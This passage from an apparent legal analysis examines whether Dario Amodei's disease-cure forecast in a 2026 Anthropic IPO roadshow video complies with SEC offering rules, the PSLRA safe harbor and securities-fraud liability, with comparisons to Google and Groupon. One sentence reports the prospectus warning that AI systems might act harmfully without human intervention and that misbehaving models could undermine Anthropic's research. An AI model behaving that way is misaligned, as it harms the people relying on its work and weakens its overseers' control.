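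The video's firmer wording is harder to defend. Amodei could have added the short condition "once AI is powerful enough", even though spoken remarks are looser than writing and a sentence or two can't include all the essay's qualifications. He included a similar condition on 19 November, the day trading began. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports him saying that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could compress a century of progress into a decade. "At this point, all we have are early results," he said, adding that experiments and clinical trials would still take time, although AI could speed them up considerably.

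Amodei probably held roughly the same view throughout and overstated it in the video, since he is unlikely to have become certain for the video and then uncertain again nine days later. People who bought shares in the IPO could watch the video before deciding, but he made his more careful remarks after they had bought.

On listing day Amodei also spoke about his father, Riccardo, who died of a disease that became far more treatable soon afterwards. Singh reported that, by Amodei's account, the cure rate rose to about 95%, and that Amodei had said in an earlier podcast that the improvement came three or four years after his father's death. The story supports a smaller claim than the one in the video. If AI brought every new treatment forward by four years, it would save many people in Riccardo's position, even if none of the four diseases became a thing of the past.

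Amodei also promised that day that Anthropic would pace the development of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Anthropic might have to miss the 2036 deadline to keep that promise, because a long delay for safety would delay powerful AI and any cures that depend on it.

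## Which rules a roadshow video must follow

US securities law let Amodei say things in the video that were not in Anthropic's prospectus, as long as they did not conflict with it. Rule 433, an SEC rule on written offers made outside the prospectus, sets that limit. The rule works within Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933, which controls when a company may offer its shares and when it may sell them.

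### The three periods of an offering

Under Section 5, a company may not offer shares to the public before it files its registration statement. Between the filing and the day the statement takes effect, the company may offer the shares but not sell them. After that day it may sell them.

The Act defines an "offer" to include every attempt to sell a security, and for decades the SEC has extended the definition to publicity that raises interest in a company before its shares go on sale. A chief executive can therefore make an offer without mentioning shares. Making an offer too early, or in a form the Act does not allow, is called gun-jumping. The securities lawyers Cohen, Davenport and colleagues listed questions this raises, such as whether a company can issue a press release about its latest product or let its chief executive speak at an industry conference.

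During the middle period, known as the waiting period, a company may make oral offers, but its written offers must take a permitted form. CertFuel's *Permissible Communications*, a study guide for securities exams, lists three: a short factual announcement, the preliminary prospectus and the free writing prospectus, which is a written or recorded offer outside the formal prospectus. Once the registration statement is effective, the company may also use other written sales material if the final prospectus comes with it or before it.

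| Period | Dates for Anthropic | What the company could do | What Amodei said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filing | to 26 October 2026 | announce the plan briefly and sound out large investors, but make no public offer | the August post on X and the remarks of 23 September |
| Waiting period | 26 October to about 18 November | make offers, with written ones only in permitted forms | the roadshow video and the conversation with Jamie Dimon |
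| After effectiveness | from about 18 November | sell shares | the remarks on listing day |

The first period lasted until 26 October because the confidential draft of 1 June did not count as a filing. Anthropic (2026) announced that draft under Rule 135, which permits a bare notice of a planned offering, and stated that the notice was not an offer. The waiting period ended when the registration statement took effect, sometime between 17 November, when Anthropic filed an amendment that still contained the standard clause postponing effectiveness, and the start of trading on the 19th.

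Anthropic also had to wait at least 15 days between its public filing and its roadshow, according to Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies. The SEC's staff sets this condition for larger companies that want a confidential review. Securities Law Blog (2017) describes the same wait as a rule for "emerging growth companies", a category for smaller businesses, but Anthropic did not tick the box for that category on its filing. Anthropic filed on 26 October and opened the roadshow on 10 November, 15 days later.

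### The August post and the summer meetings

Amodei's post of 15 August, in which he called the claim about curing cancer a cliché, falls in the first period, when public offers were illegal. The post would be hard to call an offer, and Anthropic probably never needed to argue that it wasn't one, because Rule 163A exempts a company's communications made more than 30 days before it files. One condition, according to Mondaq, is that the communication must not refer to the coming offering. The company must also take reasonable steps to prevent further distribution during the 30 days before filing.

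The post appeared 72 days before the filing, and press accounts give no sign that Amodei mentioned the IPO in it. It stayed on X, where anyone could share it, but the rule requires only steps within the company's control. His remarks of 23 September about curing most diseases came 33 days before the filing. The last day he could rely on the exemption was 25 September. After that, Anthropic would have had to argue that such a remark was not an offer, or find another exemption.

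Rule 169 was one alternative. It lets a company new to the stock market keep releasing ordinary factual information about its business, if it has done so before and intends the information for customers rather than investors. The parts of Anthropic's October blog post on drug development that describe completed research might fit the rule. Amodei's forecast would not, because the rule does not cover predictions.

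Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, relaying CNBC, described separate meetings in San Francisco where Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, took questions from prospective investors before the prospectus was public. Rule 163B allows such talks with large professional investors, before or after filing. So Anthropic could lawfully argue to them over the summer that medicine would improve public opinion of AI, but it could not have made the same pitch for its shares to the general public.

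### How an interview can cause trouble

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave an interview to *Playboy* in April 2004, shortly before the company filed for its IPO. The magazine published it in August, just before Google sold its shares. If the published interview was an offer, Google had made a written offer in a form the law did not permit.

Google dealt with this by adding the whole interview to its prospectus as an appendix. It also warned investors that if a court found a violation, it might have to buy back the IPO shares at the original price for a year afterwards, though it said it would contest any such claim. The sale went ahead, and trading began on 19 August. But adding the interview made everything Page and Brin had told the magazine part of the document on which investors could sue.

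Groupon, an online discount company, had a problem closer to Amodei's in 2011. The day after it filed for its IPO, Bloomberg News quoted its chairman, Eric Lefkofsky, saying it was going to be "wildly profitable". Groupon later told investors in its prospectus to disregard the remark. Lefkofsky's forecast of his own company's profits bore directly on its share price, whereas Amodei's prediction about the world's health has a much less direct bearing on Anthropic's profits.

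The SEC loosened the rules in 2005 with *Securities Offering Reform* (Federal Register, 2005), which also created Rule 433. A company that gives an unpaid press interview after filing its registration statement can now usually comply by filing the interview's text within four business days of learning that it was published.

### Why the law treats a video as writing

SEC rules treat recorded videos, audio recordings and web pages as written communications. A talk given live to a live audience counts as oral, even when the company streams it. Dina (2026) reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s IPO is reportedly oversubscribed as founders sell $1.75bn* that Amodei was due to join Dimon for a livestream on Friday 13 November. If he had predicted the end of cancer only there, the prediction would have been oral and Rule 433 would not have applied. Posting a recording afterwards would have made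 it a written communication.

Rule 433 defines a roadshow as an offer that includes a presentation by the company's managers about the offering and a discussion of the company, its management or the shares. A recorded roadshow is automatically a free writing prospectus, and it can include information that is not in the formal prospectus. *The Nuts and Bolts of Road Shows* (Arcella, 2010) describes the purpose of roadshows as giving prospective investors "additional information" about the company and often a more personal chance to judge its managers.

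### The conditions, and Anthropic's page

A company making its first public offering must file a prospectus with a price range before it uses any written roadshow material (Practical Law Company, 2011). Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October would not have met this requirement, because the price range was blank. The company filed an amended version on 10 November, the day it announced the range and released the video.

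Viewers must receive the latest prospectus before the video or with it. Online, a working link is enough. Anthropic's IPO page has a "Documents and FAQs" section below the video, and a link there would meet this condition if Anthropic kept it pointed at the latest version. The prospectus changed again on 17 November. The same film would have been illegal on television. A 2009 SEC staff answer on paid infomercials, reproduced by the accounting firm PwC, explains that Rule 433 is unavailable for broadcasts because no prospectus can accompany them.

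A **legend** is a short notice telling viewers that the company has filed a registration statement, that they should read the prospectus before investing, and where to get it free. Anthropic's page ends with a "Legal notice", which is the natural place for the legend, though the company could also have put it in the video itself.

The SEC does not accept every disclaimer. Anthropic stated in its written announcement of the roadshow that the announcement was not an offer to sell, which is normal in a short factual notice. Under the SEC's 2005 release, however, a company may not use a free writing prospectus to deny that it is making an offer or to disclaim responsibility for accuracy. So Anthropic could not have protected the disease forecast by adding a line that viewers should not rely on it.

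**A roadshow video must not conflict with the registration statement.** A different revenue figure for the third quarter would plainly have conflicted, but Amodei's forecast is harder to classify. The rule allows him to add information that Anthropic had not included, such as his deadline. His certainty comes closer to a conflict, because Anthropic wrote only of "potentially curing" diseases in the prospectus.

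Anthropic's lawyers could answer that Amodei was giving an opinion, which he marked with "I think", and that the company had made no contrary forecast in the prospectus. That answer would probably satisfy Rule 433. It would be weaker if Anthropic warned in its risk factors, which begin on page 26 of the October filing, that AI's medical benefits might come much later or not at all.

Under Rule 164, a company that unintentionally fails to file on time or include the legend does not break the law if it made a good-faith effort and corrects the mistake promptly. The rule does not excuse conflicts with the registration statement. It also does not protect a company that technically complies as part of a "plan or scheme to evade" Section 5, a phrase from the text in LegalFix's *Post-filing free writing prospectuses in connection with certain registered offerings*.

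A video that meets all these conditions is a lawful way to offer shares, but its statements could still be false. The safe harbor for forecasts does not cover them because it excludes IPOs. Meeting the conditions also does not settle whether buyers could sue over a misleading statement.

### Why anyone could watch it

A company normally has to file its own free writing prospectuses with the SEC by the day it first uses them. Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), a legal information site, notes that the duty depends on who prepared the material and how they distributed it. Most recorded roadshows need no filing, but a company that does not yet report to the SEC gets this exemption for its IPO only if it makes at least one genuine version available to anyone, without restriction.

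To count as genuine, the public version must include a presentation by the company's managers. If the company also shows other recorded versions to fund managers, the public one must cover the same general subjects and come out no later than the others. The versions need not be identical, so a private one could go into more detail.

Before 2005, companies generally put electronic roadshows behind passwords, so ordinary investors could not see what professionals saw. To address this long-standing complaint, the SEC made IPO companies choose between filing the recording and showing it to everyone.

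Anthropic seems to have chosen to show the video to everyone, which explains why a 42-minute sales presentation is on an open website. There may be other reasons, since Anthropic was also selling to ordinary investors and wanted them to watch. The page includes an instruction for search engines not to list it. This makes the video harder to find, but anyone with the address could open it, so the instruction is probably not a restriction under the rule.

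Anthropic does not appear to have filed a transcript, and it did not need to if the exception applied. Readers can check by searching EDGAR, the SEC's public database, for "FWP" documents under registration number 333-299633. The exception does not cover the founders' letter and the financial highlights, which are on the same page as the video, because it extends only to material that viewers receive as part of the roadshow itself. According to another staff answer in PwC's collection, a company generally has to file its own free writing prospectus even when the information is already in the registration statement.

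Anthropic's cautious statements about cures in the prospectus are in a permanent government record, while Amodei's bolder one is on a website that the company controls. Rule 433 requires a company that uses a free writing prospectus without filing it to keep it for three years after the offering begins. Anthropic's duty to keep the video would therefore end in November 2029, seven years before anyone could tell whether the forecast had come true.

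The exception also gave little benefit to people who saw only the clip on X. The clip came without a prospectus, and a viewer could easily have missed that it was part of a share offering. Anthropic was not responsible for that if the person behind the NIK account acted alone, because the rule applies to the company, its banks and others taking part in the sale. If Anthropic had posted an extract itself, separately from the roadshow, the extract would have been a separate free writing prospectus, and Anthropic would have had to include a legend and file it.

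### The page for European investors

Anthropic also ran a page for investors in Europe, where it planned to let small investors buy shares in the IPO. *Los pequeños inversores europeos podrán comprar acciones de Anthropic en la OPV* (Martín Simón, 2026) reported that Anthropic would register the prospectus in one EU country, which would make it possible to sell the shares in Spain. One member state's approval of a prospectus can be valid in the others, but each country's authorities may still police advertising there.

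In the EU, Article 22 of the Prospectus Regulation governs those advertisements. An advertisement must be recognisable as one and tell investors where to find the prospectus. It must not be inaccurate or misleading, and it must be consistent with the prospectus. The consistency requirement covers everything a company discloses about the offer, orally or in writing, even outside advertising. Making a remark live on stage instead of in a video would therefore take it outside Rule 433 but not outside the EU rule.

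Another EU regulation, from 2019, forbids advertisements to present the information in a prospectus in a "materially unbalanced way", for instance by giving bad points less prominence than good ones. This is a harder test for Amodei's sentence than the American one. He could argue that he contradicted nothing in the prospectus, but he would find it harder to argue that "relics of the past" was a balanced way to present the prospectus's "potentially curing". But he talked about risks straight afterwards, and a regulator would presumably judge the whole video rather than one sentence. The EU rules matter only if European investors received the same video as part of the offer to them.

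### The SEC's plans to change the rules

The SEC was reconsidering its rules on offering communications while Anthropic prepared its IPO. It issued proposals on 19 May 2026, and a week later its chairman, Paul Atkins, called for a broader rewrite in a speech at Stanford. According to a summary by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026), Atkins called the gun-jumping rules a "spider web" of prohibitions and exceptions and wanted "considerable reforms" to make them clearer and simpler. He said the last big change came more than 20 years earlier, before modern technology altered how companies talk to employees, customers and investors.

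Atkins asked the SEC's staff to prepare recommendations and invited the public to comment by 27 July, though the agency would also consider later comments. The agency is posting the comments in public file CLL-16. The invitation also covered other ways of going public, including direct listings, in which a company's existing shares start trading without the usual sale through underwriters.

None of this seems to have changed the law by November. A proposal has no force until the SEC's commissioners adopt a final rule, and Atkins's initiative was not yet a proposal in May. The 2005 framework, with later additions such as Rule 163B, still applied when Anthropic published the video.

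A rewrite along the lines Atkins suggested would probably have mattered more in the months before the filing, when Anthropic's executives had to watch what they said in public, than for a video that was already allowed. His point about old technology also counts against his suggestion, because the SEC wrote Rule 433 for people watching a roadshow with the prospectus one click away, and in November 2026 a clip could pass two million views on X without any link to it.

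## Why the US protection for forecasts leaves out IPOs

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies already on the stock market a special defence if a buyer sues over a forecast. Congress excluded IPOs from this defence, so it did not cover Amodei's prediction.

### What the 1995 Act protects

The Act contains a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. If a company meets the safe harbor's conditions, an investor who sues over a forecast loses, even if the forecast turned out to be badly wrong. The protection applies only to private lawsuits under the federal securities laws, so the SEC can still bring a case.

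A company needs only one of three defences, according to the text in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*:

1. The company identified the statement as forward-looking and gave "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ.
2. The statement was immaterial, meaning that a reasonable investor would not have considered it important.
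3. The investor cannot prove that the person who made the statement actually knew it was false or misleading. If the company made it, the investor must prove that an executive officer who made or approved it knew.

Law professor Amanda Rose's study of the exclusions, *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* (2022), describes a dispute over whether a good warning protects someone who knowingly makes a false forecast. According to a congressional report, courts should look only at the warning, not the speaker's state of mind, which critics called a "right to lie". Many courts have followed the report, but others have held that a warning cannot be meaningful if the speaker already knew the forecast was false.

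The safe harbor also saves companies time and money, because most courts are willing to judge the warnings at the start of a case, usually before the investor can demand internal documents.

The Act defines "forward-looking statement" more narrowly than ordinary usage does. The definition covers financial projections, statements about future economic performance, management's plans and objectives, and the assumptions behind any of these. Amodei's sentence about diseases contains no figures or plan and does not mention Anthropic. The company's lawyers could call it an assumption behind Anthropic's plans for medicine, but that argument would be weak. The definition would easily have covered a statement that Anthropic aimed to end cancer with Claude within ten years, because that is an objective.

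### The same sentence a year later

The Act's safe harbor does not cover the video of 10 November 2026, regardless of any warnings that came with it. The Act excludes any statement "made in connection with an initial public offering", which includes an IPO roadshow. It also protects only companies that already have to file regular reports with the SEC when they make the statement. Anthropic presumably didn't have to until its registration statement took effect, about a week after it released the video.

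Now suppose that Amodei repeats the sentence word for word in November 2027 on an earnings call, where a listed company's managers discuss its latest results with analysts. By then, the IPO will be long over and Anthropic will have been filing reports for a year.

For a spoken forecast, the company can put most of the warning in a document. Someone on the call has to say that the forecast is forward-looking and that results could differ materially, then name a readily available document that explains why. An annual report filed with the SEC would do if its warnings were good enough. They would have to identify important factors that could change the outcome, which a general remark that the future is uncertain would not do. For this forecast, they would probably have to mention that AI models may improve more slowly than Anthropic expects and that promising drugs often fail in trials.

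With that warning, Anthropic could use the safe harbor if the court accepted that the sentence met the Act's definition. Even without a warning, an investor would have to prove that Amodei knew the forecast was false. That would be very hard, because he had published much the same view in 2024.

| Occasion | Did Anthropic already have to file reports? | Was it part of the IPO? | Does the 1995 safe harbor apply? |
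|---|---|---|---|
| Roadshow video, 10 November 2026 | no | yes | no |
| Listing-day remarks, 19 November 2026 | almost certainly | unclear | doubtful |
| Earnings call, November 2027, with a proper warning | yes | no | yes, if the sentence meets the Act's definition |

The listing-day remarks are a difficult case because the Act does not specify when a statement stops being connected with an IPO. Rose found no authority on this. She thinks the exclusion must continue after the registration statement takes effect. Most IPO companies fail the reporting requirement until then, so an exclusion that ended at that point would rule out almost no additional statements. If she is right, the Act probably did not protect Amodei's more careful remarks on 19 November either.

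### Why a warning notice is not enough

Companies often put a paragraph headed "forward-looking statements" in their IPO material, but that paragraph does not bring them the Act's protection. The warning is a condition of one defence within the safe harbor, and a company that Congress has excluded from the safe harbor cannot qualify by meeting that condition.

Even so, *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, recommends including the paragraph in any offering material because judges have developed a separate doctrine under which warnings can help defeat a claim. However, *Growth Companies Should Disclose Financial Projections In IPO Prospectuses*, an article by the law firm Olshan, notes that the more a company distances itself from its projections, the more the SEC questions whether they belong in the prospectus.

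### The older protection in Rule 175

The SEC adopted its own safe harbor, Rule 175, in 1979, before Congress created one. The rule partly covers IPOs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a forward-looking statement is not fraudulent unless someone shows that the company made it without a reasonable basis or disclosed it "other than in good faith".

Good faith depends on whether Amodei honestly believed the forecast, and a reasonable basis depends on whether he had adequate grounds for it, so a sincere prediction based on nothing would fail the second requirement. The investor has the burden of proof, because the SEC feared that putting it on companies would discourage them from making forecasts.

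For a company that does not yet file regular reports, Rule 175 covers forecasts in a registration statement. Olshan says the SEC has repeatedly declined to extend its safe harbor rule to IPOs, but that does not match the rule's text. A revenue forecast in Anthropic's prospectus could have qualified. The prospectus's phrase about "potentially curing" diseases may not, even though it appears in a covered document, because the rule defines the statements it protects about as narrowly as the Act does.

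The rule is less likely to protect the video because Anthropic does not appear to have filed it. The rule can also cover a later statement that reaffirms a forecast in a filed document, so Anthropic could argue that Amodei was only repeating the prospectus, but his sentence went well beyond the prospectus's wording. Adding the sentence to the amendment of 17 November might have improved its chance of protection, but would also have made it part of the document on which investors can sue, as Google's *Playboy* interview was in 2004.

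Rule 175 did not cover Anthropic, but it would have added little protection. Rose points out that an honest forecast with a reasonable basis is not a false statement, so an investor who could not show that the forecast was dishonest or lacked a reasonable basis would lose even without the rule. The SEC acknowledged in 1994 that defendants seldom relied on the rule, and Congress passed the stronger protection a year later.

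### The reasons for leaving IPOs out

Congress said very little about why it excluded IPOs. The usual explanation, which Olshan attributes to the SEC, is that a company new to the market has no history of public filings that investors can use to judge its forecasts. Investors do seem to use such histories. Rose cites several studies in which share prices or analysts responded more to forecasts from companies that had forecast accurately before.

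Some groups wanted a different rule. Before Congress passed the Act, a trade group for listed companies proposed protecting only companies that had reported publicly for at least six months. A task force of the American Bar Association wanted to include IPO companies because, it said, their investors were "entitled" to forecasts too.

The argument about track records makes sense for revenue. By November 2027, Anthropic should have reported several quarters of results, which investors could compare with any predictions it had made. The argument makes much less sense for the disease forecast, because investors would learn almost nothing from a year of financial reports about whether Alzheimer's disease will be gone by 2036. The Act could protect Amodei's sentence on the earnings call, even though investors would be hardly better able to judge it then than in the roadshow.

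Rose instead explains the exclusion by how share prices form. In an established market, professional investors largely set the price, so someone who believes every forecast still pays roughly what the professionals think the shares are worth. After an IPO the price is less reliable, partly because existing shareholders have usually agreed not to sell for some months. That leaves fewer shares to trade and makes it harder to bet against an overpriced company. Anthropic's IPO covered $81 billion of shares, less than a tenth of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

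According to Rose, the exclusion is meant to scare companies out of making forecasts, so that naive investors do not overpay. It has kept companies from making them. Olshan reviewed three years of IPO filings and found no company that gave financial projections, apart from vague remarks about trends.

### The case against silence

Rose's main objection is that sensible investors want management's forecasts and know how to discount them. Investors may need forecasts more in an IPO, when there is less other information about the company. She thinks sensible investors would rather risk an occasional fraud than go without forecasts.

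Companies do share projections privately, but not with small investors. Analysts receive the projections, build them into their own estimates, and pass those estimates on to large investors in conversation. Underwriters regularly ask for projections too, and Nasdaq typically requests a monthly income forecast for the first year after an IPO. Olshan wants the SEC to extend the safe harbor to IPOs so that companies will publish what a few big investors can already find out.

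Withholding forecasts may not keep prices sensible either. Rose notes that IPO shares often jump when trading begins, even though the companies have published no forecasts. She suggests other ways to protect inexperienced buyers, such as requiring them to pass an investment exam or take professional advice before they trade in unreliable markets. Those measures would restrict investors instead of companies, and many small investors would probably resent them.

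The exclusion also does little to discourage predictions like Amodei's. If a company's forecast of next year's revenue proves wrong, it may face angry shareholders within about a year, whereas a prediction that cancer will end by 2036 can't be tested for a decade. The exclusion therefore probably gave Anthropic more reason to avoid predicting its 2027 revenue than the end of Alzheimer's, though the revenue forecast would have been far more useful to someone deciding whether to pay $83 a share.

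### The blank-check route

For some years a company could go public and still use the safe harbor by merging with a blank-check company, a shell that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a private business to combine with. The private business gets listed without its own IPO, so the two companies could publish its projections and claim the Act's protection. By Rose's figures, 613 blank-check companies raised more than $162 billion in 2021, almost as much as the $172 billion from traditional IPOs.

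John Coates, then a senior SEC official, argued in April 2021 that such a merger had the same "economic essence" as an IPO. Perkins Coie's *Is a SPAC an IPO?* (2021) called the argument worth reading but "not definitive", and reported that a House committee had released a draft bill to remove the protection. The Act already excluded offerings by blank-check companies, but the SEC's definition of the term missed most modern ones. In March 2022, the SEC proposed widening the definition to remove the protection itself. It adopted the change in January 2024, so a company like Anthropic could no longer gain the protection by choosing such a merger over an IPO.

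Rose had warned that this would still leave the two routes unequal. A company doing an IPO can avoid the risk by publishing no forecasts. In a merger, state law and the SEC's staff generally require the blank-check company to show its shareholders the projections its board relied on, even though publishing them is riskier without the safe harbor.

The evidence that projections hurt investors was mixed. In one study that Rose cites, forecasts of revenue growth swayed small investors more than institutions, the forecasts were biased, and companies with high projections did worse than comparable companies over the next two years. Another study, using more recent data, found no link between growth forecasts and later reversals in the share price. Investors who held on through these mergers did badly on average, but the shells' high costs and their sponsors' conflicts of interest may explain much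 of that.

### Whether the exclusion is about to change

The SEC could lift the IPO exclusion without Congress, because the Act allows it to make exceptions by rule. It has already made small ones, such as in 1997, when it extended the safe harbor to certain required market-risk disclosures, even in transactions the Act otherwise excludes. When a securities industry group asked in 2020 for protection in all transactions, the SEC replied that such a change would need a broader review.

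None of the SEC's 2026 proposals appears to change the exclusion. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) listed the main ones in July: optional half-yearly reporting, simpler categories of public company, reform of registered offerings, and repeal of the climate disclosure rules. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* explains the offerings proposal, which would mainly help companies that are already public sell more shares quickly.

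Atkins's separate request for ideas about IPOs could lead further, but the passages quoted in *Chairman Atkins Seeks Comments on IPO Modernization* (Ervine, 2026) do not mention forecasts. Atkins had also suggested a new safe harbor in February, but *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (Corso, 2026) described it as protection for listed companies that fail to report how highly publicised events affected them. No bill to repeal the IPO exclusion seems to be before Congress. Groups such as Better Markets would oppose any attempt to lift the exclusion. Better Markets (2026) told the SEC in July that the agency's plans for IPOs would remove "guardrails that have long protected investors".

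Even without the IPO exclusion, the safe harbor would not have covered the roadshow video, because it applies only to companies that must file regular reports, and Anthropic did not yet have to. The SEC would also have had to extend the safe harbor to companies without that duty, which the Act allows. Even then, Anthropic would have had to persuade a court that a sentence about the world's diseases was a forecast about its own business.

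## Whether the prediction could support a lawsuit

People who bought shares in Anthropic's IPO could sue over the video under a law that does not require them to prove dishonesty. They would probably lose, because Amodei gave an opinion he seems to hold about the distant future, and courts rarely treat such opinions as false statements. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over the prediction, and no official inquiry into it has become public.

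### Which laws reach the video

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out something important when it took effect. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated properly.

Section 11 covers only the registration statement, though. Under the SEC's 2005 rules, a free writing prospectus such as the video is not part of that document unless the company puts it there, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have done so. Rule 408 largely blocks the argument that a forecast important enough for the video should also have been in the registration statement, because using information in a free writing prospectus does not by itself oblige a company to add it there. The prospectus's phrase about "potentially curing" diseases does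 fall under Section 11, but it is worded so cautiously that a buyer would struggle to prove it false.

Section 12(a)(2) of the same Act does cover the video. It applies to misleading statements in a prospectus or an oral communication used to sell shares in a public offering, so it would also cover Amodei's live conversation with Jamie Dimon. The buyer does not have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone or that the statement influenced the purchase. Once the buyer shows that the statement was misleading and important, Anthropic must prove that it did not know the statement was misleading and could not have found out with reasonable care.

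A buyer can sue only a seller under Section 12(a)(2). In most IPOs the company sells its shares to underwriters, who resell them to the public, so some courts concluded that the company was not the public's seller. The SEC responded with Rule 159A, which treats the company as a seller when it uses its own free writing prospectus. Amodei might also count as a seller, because he was promoting an offering in which he stood to make about $250 million. In *Pinter v. Dahl* (1988), a case about a neighbouring part of Section 12, the Supreme Court held that a seller can include someone who solicits a purchase partly for personal gain.

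Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, bans fraud in any purchase or sale of securities. It applies to videos, speeches and posts on X, but the buyer has to prove much more. The buyer must show that the speaker intended to deceive people or was reckless, which roughly means ignoring an obvious danger of misleading them. The buyer must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

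When shares trade on an established market, courts usually presume that buyers relied on a public lie, on the theory that it affected the price they all paid. The federal appeals court in New York refused in 2006 to extend that presumption to IPO shares, which have no market price yet. Each IPO buyer might therefore have to show that they had heard the disease forecast and relied on it, which would make it very hard for thousands of buyers to sue together.

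Section 17(a) of the 1933 Act also bans fraud in selling securities, but most courts let only the government enforce it. The Supreme Court decided in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the SEC needs to prove only negligence under two of the section's three parts. The agency doesn't have to show that any buyer lost money, so a high share price would not be a defence.

| Law | Who can use it | What they must prove about honesty or care | Does it reach the video? |
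|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | buyers who can trace their shares to the registration statement | nothing, against the company | no, unless Anthropic made the video part of that statement |
| Section 12(a)(2) | buyers in the offering | nothing; the seller must prove reasonable care | yes |
| Rule 10b-5 | buyers in the offering or later, and the SEC | intent or recklessness | yes |
| Section 17(a) | the SEC and federal prosecutors | negligence is enough for the SEC under two parts | yes |

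### Whether the forecast was too vague or unimportant

Anthropic's lawyers would probably start by calling the forecast puffery, meaning praise or optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "An age of miracles" surely is puffery. The disease prediction is harder to call puffery, because Amodei named four diseases and gave a time limit. But a judge could reasonably decide that "relics of the past" is too vague for investors to rely on.

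Even a precise statement has to be important enough to count as material. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts assess uncertain events by weighing how likely the event is against how much it would matter. If ending the four diseases would add $500 billion to Anthropic's value, and the video raised a buyer's estimate of the chance by one percentage point, the forecast would add $5 billion to that buyer's valuation of the company. That is half a percent of a $1 trillion valuation. The $500 billion and the one percentage point are invented, but the example suggests why an astonishing forecast could still have little effect on the price.

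Anthropic would find it a little awkward to argue that the forecast was unimportant after putting it in a sales video. It could point out that buyers who followed the news would have known the forecast was contested. Constantin reported on 12 November, about six days before Anthropic set the price, that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and several doctors had called the timeline impossible.

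### Whether the warnings protect it

Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts dismiss a claim over a forecast if the warnings that came with it would have kept a reasonable investor from being misled. Courts created this doctrine, so Congress's exclusion of IPOs from the 1995 safe harbor does not affect it.

In a well-known example, investors sued over bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but the casino did not. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against the bondholders because the same prospectus contained warnings about the specific risks, including strong competition and the casino's lack of operating history. The court added that a vague or standard warning would not have been enough.

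Anthropic warned investors at length. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. At 250 words a minute, reading Anthropic's would take more than four and a half hours, while the video lasts 42 minutes.

Most of the warnings that made headlines were about AI doing harm. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of systems acting harmfully without human intervention. Anthropic also disclosed that its models do a growing share of its research, and that misbehaving models could undermine that work. This last warning is relevant to Amodei's forecast, which assumes that AI research can be trusted, but it would protect Anthropic better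 if the company had tied it to drug development. The warning about existential risks is severe, but it does not cover delays in developing cancer drugs.

The filing also covers risks from Anthropic's reputation and opinions. Nolan listed Amodei's reputation among the risk factors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quoted a warning that the company's stance on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". An investor could learn from these passages that public controversy might hurt the business, but not that the chief executive might be wrong about Alzheimer's disease.

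IPO prospectuses usually also have a separate notice about forecasts. *Special Note Regarding Forward-Looking Statements*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, describes the standard version as listing factors that could hurt future performance and referring to the detailed risk factors. Its sample text covers forward-looking statements in the prospectus "about us and our industry". If Anthropic used similar wording, the notice would be a poor fit for Amodei's sentence, which was a forecast about the world's health made in a video. The risk factors would matter far more to a court than the notice.

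A warning in the registration statement that cures might come slowly would also have had a drawback, because it would have made the video look less consistent with the statement. The simplest way to avoid this conflict was for Amodei to include the same warning in the video.

### What the law requires of an opinion

The main obstacle for a buyer is *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision on when a company can be liable for an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. When investors sued, the Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

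Under the Court's ruling, buyers can still win if they prove that the speaker did not hold the opinion, that the opinion contained a false statement of fact, or that the speaker misled a reasonable investor by leaving out something about the opinion's basis. *Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to other securities claims and to forecasts.

Where "I think" appears in Amodei's sentence probably matters less under this test than in ordinary conversation. Nobody can know in 2026 what diseases people will have in 2036, so a court would most likely treat the whole sentence as an opinion.

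It would be very hard to prove that Amodei did not believe his prediction, because he had been making much the same forecast since 2024. His August post about public distrust would sound bad in court, but it did not admit that he doubted the prediction. A shareholder who sued would need evidence such as an internal message from Amodei telling a colleague that he really expected cures around 2050.

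A false fact inside the opinion is also hard to find. The one candidate is the start of the passage, which in Reece's transcription reads "We look at things like cancer". "Look at" more naturally means "consider" here, and I doubt many viewers heard it as a description of laboratory work. A determined lawyer could still argue that it told investors Anthropic was researching all four diseases. That would be a claim about the present, and possibly a false one, because Anthropic's own drug programme concentrates on neglected diseases.

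The remaining possibility is an omission, for which the Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors would assume the company had checked. The Court also said that a speaker need not mention every fact against an opinion, because people know that forming one involves weighing evidence.

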